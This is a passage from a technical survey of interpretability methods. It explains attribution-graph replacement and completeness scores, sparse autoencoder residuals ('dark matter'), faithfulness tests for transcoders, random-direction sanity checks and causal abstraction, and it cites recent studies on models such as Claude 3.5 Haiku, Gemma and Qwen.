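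$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

the strength of the source times the weight of its connection to the target. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since the transcoder can't explain where the residual came from.

One prompt in *Circuit Tracing* names a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and stops after the "N" of its acronym, which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the corresponding letter in the correct position, and these feed the output "DAG".

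Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature that is active on the tokens after option B. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns. Freezing attention doesn't create error nodes, so a graph can miss the main step without its scores reflecting the omission.

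Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph to the nodes that most influence the output. For another made-up acronym, a lightly pruned graph had 236 nodes and a completeness score (one of the two scores defined below) of 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues shrink the graphs further for the diagrams they discuss, grouping similar features by hand and dropping those they find uninteresting. They deliberately don't score these diagrams, so the published scores apply to much larger graphs than the diagrams people read.

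### The replacement score and the completeness score

Both scores measure how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, spell out the definitions. First make all edge weights positive and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If $\hat A_{v,u}$ is the rescaled edge from $u$ to $v$, then

$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots$$

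adds up the influence along paths of every length. For an output node $t$, the replacement score is the influence that starts at the prompt's tokens,

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{t,e}.$$

All other influence starts at error nodes. The completeness score looks at one node at a time. Let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s input that doesn't come directly from an error node. Then

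$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\,f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}},$$

where the sum covers the features and the output node itself, which counts with a weight of 1.

Take a graph with one feature. The output receives 0.7 of its input from the feature and 0.3 from an error node, and the feature receives 0.8 from the prompt and 0.2 from another error node. Only one path leads from the prompt to the output, so the replacement score is $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. For completeness, the output has weight 1 and share 0.7, and the feature has weight 0.7 and share 0.8:

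$$\frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.7} = \frac{1.26}{1.7} \approx 0.74.$$

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it counts all the input the output gets from the feature as explained, even though part of the feature's own input is unexplained. The gap widens in longer chains. If every node gets 90% of its input from non-error nodes, completeness is 0.9 at any length, but the replacement score is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ after two steps and $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ after ten.

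Both scores ignore the signs of contributions, so neither is a fraction of the output's value. Suppose features add 8 to the output's value and error nodes subtract 2. The features' share is $8/(8+2) = 0.8$, but the net value is 6, and without the error nodes it would be 8, a third higher.

For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report the following scores for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features in each case:

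| Surrogate | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal but the replacement scores are far apart, perhaps mainly because the cross-layer transcoder's graphs have shorter paths. On a different example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If each step keeps 0.80 of the influence with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with separate ones, the replacement scores should be about $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$, which is close to the reported values.

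Shorter graphs are easier to read, but they may leave out steps that the network takes. On an analogy about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders showed a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original network works through those steps, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

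### Results from 2026

Zhuo and colleagues changed the rule that determines which features activate in a cross-layer transcoder. They compared four methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 36 layers. They averaged the graph scores over 100 prompts, again keeping only those the model answered correctly.

| Method of selecting features | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
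|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Strongest across a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Ten strongest in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Strongest across all layers (Cross-Layer TopK) | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK does best on all three measures, though its lead in completeness is tiny. The order of the other rows depends on the measure. JumpReLU leaves the most variance unexplained but has the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute that high score to its larger number of active features, which provide more paths for influence to avoid error nodes.

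An average over layers also hides large differences between them. With ten features in every layer, the unexplained variance was below 4% in the last layer and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK moved features towards the middle layers, so it fitted 27 layers better and the last nine worse.

Doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by only about 11%. At that rate, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features, far beyond the fourfold range that the experiments covered.

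*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents free software for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing attribution graphs. On the small models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, they report that their transcoders explain about 70% to 80% of the variance, with replacement scores around 0.8 and completeness around 0.95. These scores are higher than those for Qwen3-8B-Base, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the transcoders are better. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy. Reconstruction error remains the training target, as a stand-in for the score.

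Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how language models store and retrieve facts about a user. For Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model they tested, the replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 98.7% of prompts, or about 148 of 150. The prompts followed three fixed templates, one of which asked the model to choose among four commands, so the predictions may have been easy to match. The result therefore doesn't show an improvement on the 50% from 2025.

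Mao and colleagues also build their replacement models with error terms, but they don't make clear whether the test included them. They found no circuit for storing or retrieving facts in the smallest model, and they cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. If the test included the error terms, the agreement can't rule this out, because it would be near-perfect by construction.

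### Good reconstruction and good replacement

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) distinguish two kinds of match. Reconstruction is how closely the surrogate reproduces each MLP layer's output, and replacement is how closely the whole network's predictions match the original ones when the surrogate is substituted. They measure replacement by KL divergence and agreement on the top token. Despite its name, they class an attribution graph's replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, because it depends on the size of the error nodes and not on the network's behavior without them.

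One alternative to a transcoder is the MLP layer itself with most of its neurons switched off. This method keeps only the most active neurons for each token, typically 32 to 128, and sets the rest to zero. It treats positive and negative values of a neuron as two separate features. The method works badly on its own but much better with a linear map trained to correct each layer's output. The corrected layers had a lower KL divergence than transcoders in every model tested, even though they left more variance unexplained.

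The two measures can give different results because squared error weights each direction in an activation by how much it varies, whether or not later layers use it. If 30% of the variance lies in directions that no later layer uses, a surrogate can miss all of it without changing any prediction. Shi and colleagues describe such a case, in which an ordinary autoencoder devoted 593 features to a cluster around one high-variance direction, while one trained partly on the network's predictions used two. Ablating that direction after the first token barely changed the output. Conversely, a small error could badly distort the predictions if it lies in a direction the network relies on.

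Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the network's behaviour. But the comparison favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, whereas standard transcoder training uses only reconstruction error and sparsity. A fairer test would also train the transcoders to reduce KL divergence.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found, independently of this comparison, that many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons, reading and writing almost the same directions. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, such features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. Transcoders still did much better than neurons on narrow concepts. In a search for features that detect particular two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder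 feature contained the phrase in 76% of cases, while the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never did.

A graph score means little without the number of active features. If all of an MLP layer's neurons stay on, there is no residual and the replacement score is 1, but the layer is no simpler. With 10 to 100 active features per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the sparsified MLP layers, but TopK transcoders did not.

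### A residual in the weights

Parameter decomposition, which Shi and colleagues treat as a separate family of methods, splits up the network's weights instead of its activations. It writes a weight matrix as $W = \sum_c P_c + \Delta$, where each $P_c$ is a simple component and $\Delta$ is the residual. Since the weights are the same for every input, a researcher can compute $\Delta$ exactly without test inputs. For an input $x$, the combined output of the components differs from that of $W$ by at most $\|\Delta\|\,\|x\|$, where $\|\Delta\|$ is the largest factor by which $\Delta$ can stretch a vector. But an explanation is readable only if a few components are enough for each input. Leaving out the others adds an error that depends on the input and can be large even when $\Delta$ is small.

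## What is in the part that the surrogate leaves unexplained?

Interpretability researchers often call the part that a surrogate leaves unexplained "dark matter". They use the term for at least three quantities, none of which determines the others. The most studied is the residual of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers have found that much of this residual follows a simple pattern and that it shrinks only slowly as the autoencoder grows.

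### Three kinds of dark matter

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" to mean unexplained variance in activations. In an attribution graph, the term can instead mean the share of influence on the output that comes from error nodes, which is 1 minus the replacement score. It can also mean the prompts that researchers couldn't explain. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which reports Anthropic's case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimates that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

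The table combines this estimate with figures from Ameisen and colleagues for the same model and for their 18-layer research model.

| What remains unexplained | Share of what | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | The MLP layers' outputs, over many tokens | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Influence from error nodes | All influence on the output, for one prompt | 39% | – |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | The prompts the researchers tried | – | about 75% |

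No formula converts one row into another. Suppose an MLP layer's output has two independent parts, and the transcoder perfectly reproduces the first, which holds 90% of the variance, but entirely misses the second, which holds the other 10%. The error node then accounts for all of the layer's influence on the model's answer if the answer depends only on the second part, and none of it if the answer depends only on the first. So an unexplained variance of 10% is compatible with any share of influence from 0 to 100%.

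The error nodes' share of influence doesn't determine whether a person will find the graph satisfying. Even if that share is small, the graph may contain hundreds of features that nobody can make sense of, or leave out the main step because it happened in the attention patterns. A graph with strong error nodes may still show one clear path. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct one. They count such cases as successes, but stress that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

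A surrogate may show no sign of a computation because the model never did it. When Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned rhyme word in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned at all. We can't tell which from the unexplained variance, because it is an average over all kinds of text.

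### Splitting the residual in two

Engels and colleagues examined the residuals of 329 sparse autoencoders for three open language models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama family. They wanted to know whether the residual $r = h - \hat h$ was noise or had some structure that the autoencoder had failed to capture. To find out, they looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the residual from the original activation, and wrote

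$$r(h) = Bh + n(h),$$

leaving out a constant term. They call $Bh$ the linear error and the remainder $n(h)$ the nonlinear error.

Suppose, for example, that an activation has two features at right angles, with strengths $a$ and $b$, and the autoencoder has learned only the first. It reconstructs $a$ as 0 when $a$ is below 1 and exactly otherwise. The residual then always contains $b$, which is a linear function of the activation. It also contains $a$, but only when $a$ is below 1. If $a$ is 0, 0.5 or 3, this part of the residual is 0, 0.5 or 0, and no straight line passes through those three points. A feature the autoencoder has not learned therefore tends to add linear error, while mistakes in reconstructing the features it has learned can add nonlinear error.

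Engels and colleagues fitted the matrix on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations from ordinary text and tested it on the rest. The $R^2$ for predicting the residual ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders, and was lower for those with more features or more active features per token. The matrix does more than correct for reconstructions that are too short, although those of the Gemma autoencoders were about 10% shorter than the activations. If that were all it did, $Bh$ would point in nearly the same direction as $h$, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the measured similarity was about 0.5.

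The squared length of the residual was even easier to predict. A weighted sum of the activation's entries predicted it with an $R^2$ between 70% and 95%. Engels and colleagues give this range for all their autoencoders, but they also say that the values are low in the first few layers and fall steeply in the last few.

This is what one would expect if the residual consisted mostly of missing features. Suppose all features have directions $d_i$ at right angles, each of length 1, and each feature is either off or on with a fixed strength $s_i$. If the residual is the sum of the active missing features, its squared length is the sum of their $s_i^2$. Let $v$ be the sum of $s_i d_i$ over all the missing features. Then

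$$v \cdot h = \sum_{\text{active missing } i} s_i^2 = \|r\|^2,$$

so one fixed set of weights predicts the squared length perfectly. Real features overlap and vary in strength, which makes the prediction less exact.

The linear error can be predicted from the original activation, but that doesn't explain it. The prediction, $Bh$, uses a matrix with millions of entries, none of which corresponds to a concept a person could name. Engels and colleagues suggest giving autoencoders a small dense channel for this part of the error. That would improve reconstruction, but the channel's contents would still need an explanation.

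### Is the nonlinear part really different?

Engels and colleagues argue that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features and probably consists mostly of mistakes that the autoencoder introduces. They first showed that the squared length of the nonlinear error is harder to predict from the activation than that of the linear error. They then trained a new autoencoder on each error. The one trained on the nonlinear error left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear error. The features it learned were also about five percentage points less interpretable in a test where a language model used a written description of each feature to predict when it would be active.

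These differences are all in the same direction, but five percentage points is a small gap. If the nonlinear error contained no unlearned features, one might expect a new autoencoder to do far worse on it.

The researchers also tested the method on data whose features they knew, by treating an autoencoder's reconstructions as the original activations. They hid some of the features and added random noise to both the activations and the reconstructions. The noise in the activations represented dense structure that no sparse autoencoder could learn, and the noise in the reconstructions represented the autoencoder's own errors. Their estimates of the two amounts of noise had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts they had added. But when they built the activations from random directions instead of learned ones, the method failed even without noise. The split therefore depends on how a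 network's features are arranged, which researchers don't know for real activations.

Attempts to remove the nonlinear error had limited success. Engels and colleagues kept the autoencoder's features but used a slower search to choose which ones to activate and how strongly. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They also found that the features of earlier parts of the network could predict 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and at most about 10% of the whole residual.

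### Does the residual vanish with more features?

For one middle layer of the larger Gemma model, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the fraction of variance unexplained by autoencoders with different numbers of features $W$ and about 60 active features per token:

$$\text{unexplained}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}.$$

The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at 0.122. If the curve is right, the unexplained variance has three components. One comes from features that a larger autoencoder would learn, and it shrinks as $W$ grows. The other two would remain at any size. They are the nonlinear error and a linear error of $0.186 - 0.122 = 0.064$.

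| Number of features | Features not yet learned | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.31 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.22 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.19 |

Giving an autoencoder 64 times as many features reduces the unexplained variance by less than a third, and the nonlinear share of the error rises from 39% to 56%. Large autoencoders mostly have high error on the same tokens as small ones. Multiplying a small autoencoder's squared error on each token by a constant predicts much of the variation in a large autoencoder's squared error.

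The floor of 0.186 is an extrapolation. Engels and colleagues fitted their curve to autoencoders with between about 16,000 and one million features, and a curve with no floor, $0.70\,W^{-0.084}$, stays within about 0.01 of theirs over this whole range. At a billion features, their curve gives 0.19 and the alternative gives 0.12. The number of active features also varied slightly around 60 from one autoencoder to another, which makes the two curves harder to tell apart. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly as the autoencoders grew.

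There is also a mathematical reason why the floor can't apply to every possible autoencoder. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature, by having a separate feature for every possible activation. Such an autoencoder would explain nothing, since its features would only list the activations, and in a space of thousands of dimensions it would need an impractically large number of them. But because it is possible in principle, any real floor must come from the training method or from limits on size, and a better method might lower it. A proved floor would have to state those conditions and show that no autoencoder satisfying them could do better.

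Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, also found that a constant term greatly improved the fit of their own curves. Their formula for autoencoders trained on GPT-4 has a floor that depends on the number of active features per token, $k$:

$$\text{floor}(k) \approx 0.267\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The formula gives a floor of about 0.199 for 32 active features and 0.177 for 128, so using four times as many features to explain each token lowers the floor by only 11%. At 60 active features it gives 0.189, very close to the 0.186 from Gemma. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two teams used different models and layers and trained their autoencoders differently. Still, the agreement makes it less likely that the floor is peculiar to one collection of autoencoders.

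Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain more than sparse features, such as random noise. If so, part of the residual would contain nothing to explain. They also found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error with the same number of active features. An autoencoder size that works well for a small model may therefore leave more of a large model's activations unexplained.

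### Narrowing the subject

Another way to reduce the number of missing features is to train the autoencoder on fewer topics. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) gives an example of what broad training can miss. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but a 34-million-feature autoencoder trained on its activations had features for only about 60% of them.

O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models only on medical questions and answers, about 195,000 examples. These autoencoders explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones from Gemma Scope. They also left a smaller residual, and less of it was linear. An autoencoder that doesn't need features for poetry or computer code has room for more medical ones, so this result supports the view that much of the linear error comes from unlearned features.

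O'Neill and colleagues go further and conclude that a domain-specific autoencoder of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. The smaller linear error isn't enough to establish this, since the nonlinear error may also affect the model's answers. A narrow training set also limits where an auditor can use the autoencoder. An auditor who examined a chatbot with a medical autoencoder would have no reason to trust the autoencoder's score on a conversation about explosives.

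### How much harm a residual does

Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear error affects the network's performance. They replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, added back either the linear or the nonlinear error, and measured how much of the increase in loss caused by the reconstruction each addition removed. Each removed roughly as much as expected from its size, the linear error perhaps slightly more. So leaving out the nonlinear error makes the network's predictions worse, even if the autoencoder introduced most of that error.

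Engels and colleagues recount an earlier finding that replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction worsens the network's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. This seemed to mean that autoencoders make unusually damaging errors.

Later experiments replaced the random direction with the direction from one real activation to another, and the difference in harm disappeared. A likely reason is that a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions mostly points where the network's activations rarely vary, and may have little effect on later layers. The difference between two real activations lies along directions the network uses. Autoencoder errors may therefore be no more harmful than other realistic errors. But the same experiments show that two residuals of equal length can do very different amounts of harm, so an auditor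 can't judge from length alone how much a residual matters.

Gao and colleagues found an especially large drop in performance despite a high score. They replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features. The loss recovered was 98.2% compared with zero ablation, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

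The J-space experiment of July 2026 showed more directly that a component with little of the variance can have a large effect on a model's answers. The researchers split concept vectors, which represent individual concepts in a model's activations, into a small component and a remainder. The small component held 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it changed the model's answer in 59% of cases, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

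A surrogate that reproduced the remainder perfectly but left out the small component would explain 93 to 94% of the variance in these vectors. That would be an excellent score for a sparse autoencoder, but the surrogate would usually miss what determined the answer. One that reproduced only the small component would be much more useful for predicting the effect of a swap, even though it would explain only 6 to 7% of the variance. The remainder could still matter for something other than the answer, such as the style of the text, so its importance depends on what the auditor wants to know.

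Replacement scores avoid part of this problem by measuring influence instead of variance, but they don't show what the error nodes contain. For example, when Anthropic's researchers examined a garbled request that the model had refused, the attribution graph didn't show why the model refused, because the reason was hidden in error nodes.

An error node has no incoming edges, so a researcher tracing the refusal back through the graph has to stop there. She can measure how strongly the node pushed the model towards refusing, but she can't see which part of the request caused it. The model might have recognised a harmful request despite the garbling, or it might refuse any garbled text. An auditor needs to know which, because a model that refuses only garbled text could answer the same request once somebody corrects the spelling.

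## Does a surrogate that gives the same outputs work in the same way?

A surrogate can match a network's output on every input and still get there by different steps. Take a small network with four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each equal to 1 or −1. It should output 1 if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$, and 0 otherwise. Its first layer computes

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

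The sum $e+f$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 when they are equal, and $g+h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer computes the output as $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$.

A surrogate could calculate the output directly from the inputs. Only four of the 16 possible inputs give an output of 1, so the surrogate needs one unit for each. The unit for the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, which is 1 for that input and 0 for the other 15. The four units sum to the network's output on all 16 inputs, so nobody could tell the surrogate from the network by comparing outputs.

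A researcher can tell the network and the surrogate apart by changing an internal value. For the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, both $e$ and $g$ are 1. If she sets $e$ to 0, the network's output drops to 0, but the surrogate's output stays at 1, even if the surrogate also calculates $e$. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely a surrogate's response to such changes matches the network's. An auditor needs it to predict from the surrogate what will happen when something inside the network is removed or strengthened.

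### Changing features in both models

The local replacement model is built to match the original network on one prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues had to test it by changing features.

In one experiment, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the attribution graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much the activations of later features changed in the original network. They compared these changes with the influence that the graphs assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items, was 0.72. The graphs therefore ranked the effects fairly well, but the correlation would be just as high if every predicted effect were ten times too large. The experiment compared only absolute sizes, so the correlation also doesn't measure whether the graphs correctly predicted which effects were positive or negative.

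Part of this agreement is nearly automatic, because if feature A writes in a direction that feature B reads, and the attention patterns are frozen, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the real test is whether the change in B then affects a third feature, C, as the graph predicts. The experimenters calculate the altered MLP outputs once and hold them fixed over a range of layers, because a feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers and its effect could otherwise be counted twice.

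In a broader experiment, researchers made the same change to the local replacement model and the original network, then compared how their activations shifted in later layers. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A surrogate that predicted no shift would have an error of 1. Two shifts of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so the surrogate's shift could typically have the right size but point about 37 degrees away from the network's.

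The discrepancies compound over further layers. The direction of the shift gradually becomes less accurate, and its size can become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local model freezes the rescaling steps, which in the original network adjust to the size of the activations. They also froze the original network's attention patterns for this comparison, and the two models might have differed more if those patterns had been free to change.

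Separate transcoders for each layer predicted the direction of a change's effects about as well as cross-layer transcoders did. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change but grew slightly faster after that. These results don't show that cross-layer transcoders predict the effects of changes much better, even though their replacement scores are much higher.

The case studies reported more successes, partly because the experimenters had more freedom. They usually changed several features at once, and they tried different layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features well past zero. In the acronym example, suppressing the "say a word with A in second place" feature at the standard strength barely changed the output, and an effect appeared only at five times that strength. Ameisen and colleagues describe this kind of validation as very coarse.

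### Are cross-layer transcoders rewarded for skipping steps?

A cross-layer transcoder can learn the same shortcut as the surrogate in the four-input example, because its first-layer features can write directly to the second layer's output. Researchers trained one on all 16 inputs, and it reproduced both layers perfectly without activating a second-layer feature. It had learned a lookup table of eight first-layer features. Separate transcoders trained on the same network did capture the second layer's use of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

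The training penalty encourages the shortcut. The penalty on each active feature depends on the length of all the vectors it writes, joined into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$, while nine separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 9. The penalty also levels off for strong features, so the extra writing adds even less to it. Once an early feature is active, having it write the results of later steps too therefore adds little to the penalty.

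The small example doesn't show how many features the shortcut can need. Suppose there were ten pairs of inputs instead of two, and the output were 1 only if every pair differed. A lookup table would need $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ features to compute the output, compared with 21 for the two-step method. But only one feature in the table would be active when the output is 1, compared with 11 for the two-step method. The penalty therefore favours the table, while the limit on the number of features favours the two-step method. We can't tell from the example which matters more in a large language model.

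Real models provide some indirect evidence. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the output came from the first two layers when a cross-layer transcoder was used, but it was spread fairly evenly across layers when separate transcoders were used. However, cross-layer transcoders are designed to merge features that persist through many layers, so some of this shift toward early layers is intended.

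The two methods can also give different explanations of the same answer. Gemma 2 2B completes a phrase from a standard software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The separate transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggested that the model combines general grammar with some memorised text. The cross-layer transcoder had no such features, and its explanation suggested pure memorisation. The grammar features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 other prompts. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling" in the real licence and made other "-ing" words, such as "publishing", more likely in an invented one. This is good evidence that the features affect the model's output, but memorisation may still be the main reason the model predicts "sell", as the cross-layer transcoder's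 explanation implies.

Researchers disagree about why skipped steps matter. Some think they matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. This happens in the four-input example when $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, where the network outputs 1 and the four-unit shortcut outputs 0. Others think a faithful surrogate must do more than predict correctly, because two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly and still use different methods. The first view is enough for an auditor who only wants to predict outputs, but not for one who plans to alter the network.

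One proposed remedy is to penalise the length of the vector a feature writes to each layer separately, so that writing to nine layers incurs a penalty of 9 instead of 3. A researcher who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers. The remedy may not work, or the original penalty may not be the main cause of the spread.

### Would random directions score as well?

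If a sparse autoencoder's features are parts of the network's calculation, replacing them with random directions should lower the autoencoder's scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B. One control fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. A looser control let each direction move, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

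The table shows results for one middle layer. The rows come from slightly different autoencoders, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test | Trained directions | Kept near a random start | Fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Predicting when a feature is active from a written description | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |
| Detecting a concept with a single feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 |
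| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | about 0.6 |

In the editing test, for example, the researchers swap some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

Most of the near-matches come from the looser control, which still gave the autoencoder plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the scores for explained variance and editing fell considerably. Detecting a concept with a single feature was just as accurate with random directions as with trained ones, so a good score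 on that test is almost no evidence that the directions are right.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly the wrong parts. Korznikov and colleagues use these results to criticize the tests and don't conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless.

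A test on a known circuit in GPT-2 small gave a clearer answer. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model can fill in "Mary", and researchers have identified the attention heads involved. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) built reference dictionaries for this circuit by hand. These approximate its activations with as few as three active features, and replacing a single feature is enough to change one of the names or the order of the names. A survey by Shi and colleagues reports that autoencoders with random fixed decoders were markedly worse than trained ones for controlling the circuit by editing a few features, but it gives no figure for the gap.

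Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLP layers they replace. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Most of the agreement came from transcoder features that are near copies of single neurons. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, the MLP layer with only its strongest neurons left on matched the full layer's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did.

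They also trained transcoders twice from different random starting points. With about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were near copies of neurons. With one million features, only about 22,000 (roughly 2%) had a match. Around half of these weren't near copies of neurons, so neurons don't account for everything that transcoders learn reliably. But if most features change with the starting point, a graph made from them may depend partly on it too.

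### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Causal abstraction gives a formal standard for when a simple explanation describes a network's steps. The researcher writes the explanation as a small causal model and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. For the four-input network, the variables could be $P$ ("$a$ and $b$ differ") and $Q$ ("$c$ and $d$ differ"), with the output "$P$ and $Q$". She would match $P$ to $e$ and $f$, and $Q$ to $g$ and $h$.

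She tests this with interchange interventions. She runs the network on one input, replaces $e$ and $f$ with their values from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the causal model predicts. Suppose the original input has $a = b$ but $c \neq d$, so the output is 0. If she takes $e$ and $f$ from an input where $a \neq b$, the causal model predicts an output of 1, and the network outputs 1. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that are correct. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, explain that if the accuracy is 100%, the causal model is a faithful explanation under the interventions performed, but that few explanations reach 100%.

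The accuracy depends on which pairs of inputs the researcher uses. On random pairs, the surrogate that skips from the inputs to the output would be 75% accurate, even though it ignores the change to $e$ and $f$. That change should alter the output only when $P$ differs between the inputs and $Q$ is true, which happens in a quarter of random pairs, and the surrogate would get all of those wrong.

Low accuracy can therefore be more informative when an exchange should switch the answer. An earlier study looked for a single direction in GPT-2's MLP layers for the order of the names in the sentence about Mary and John. Interchange intervention accuracy was at most 4.2%, though the network got 91.6% of the answers right. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They report interchange intervention accuracy of around 85% for a simple reasoning task in another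 language model, Alpaca.

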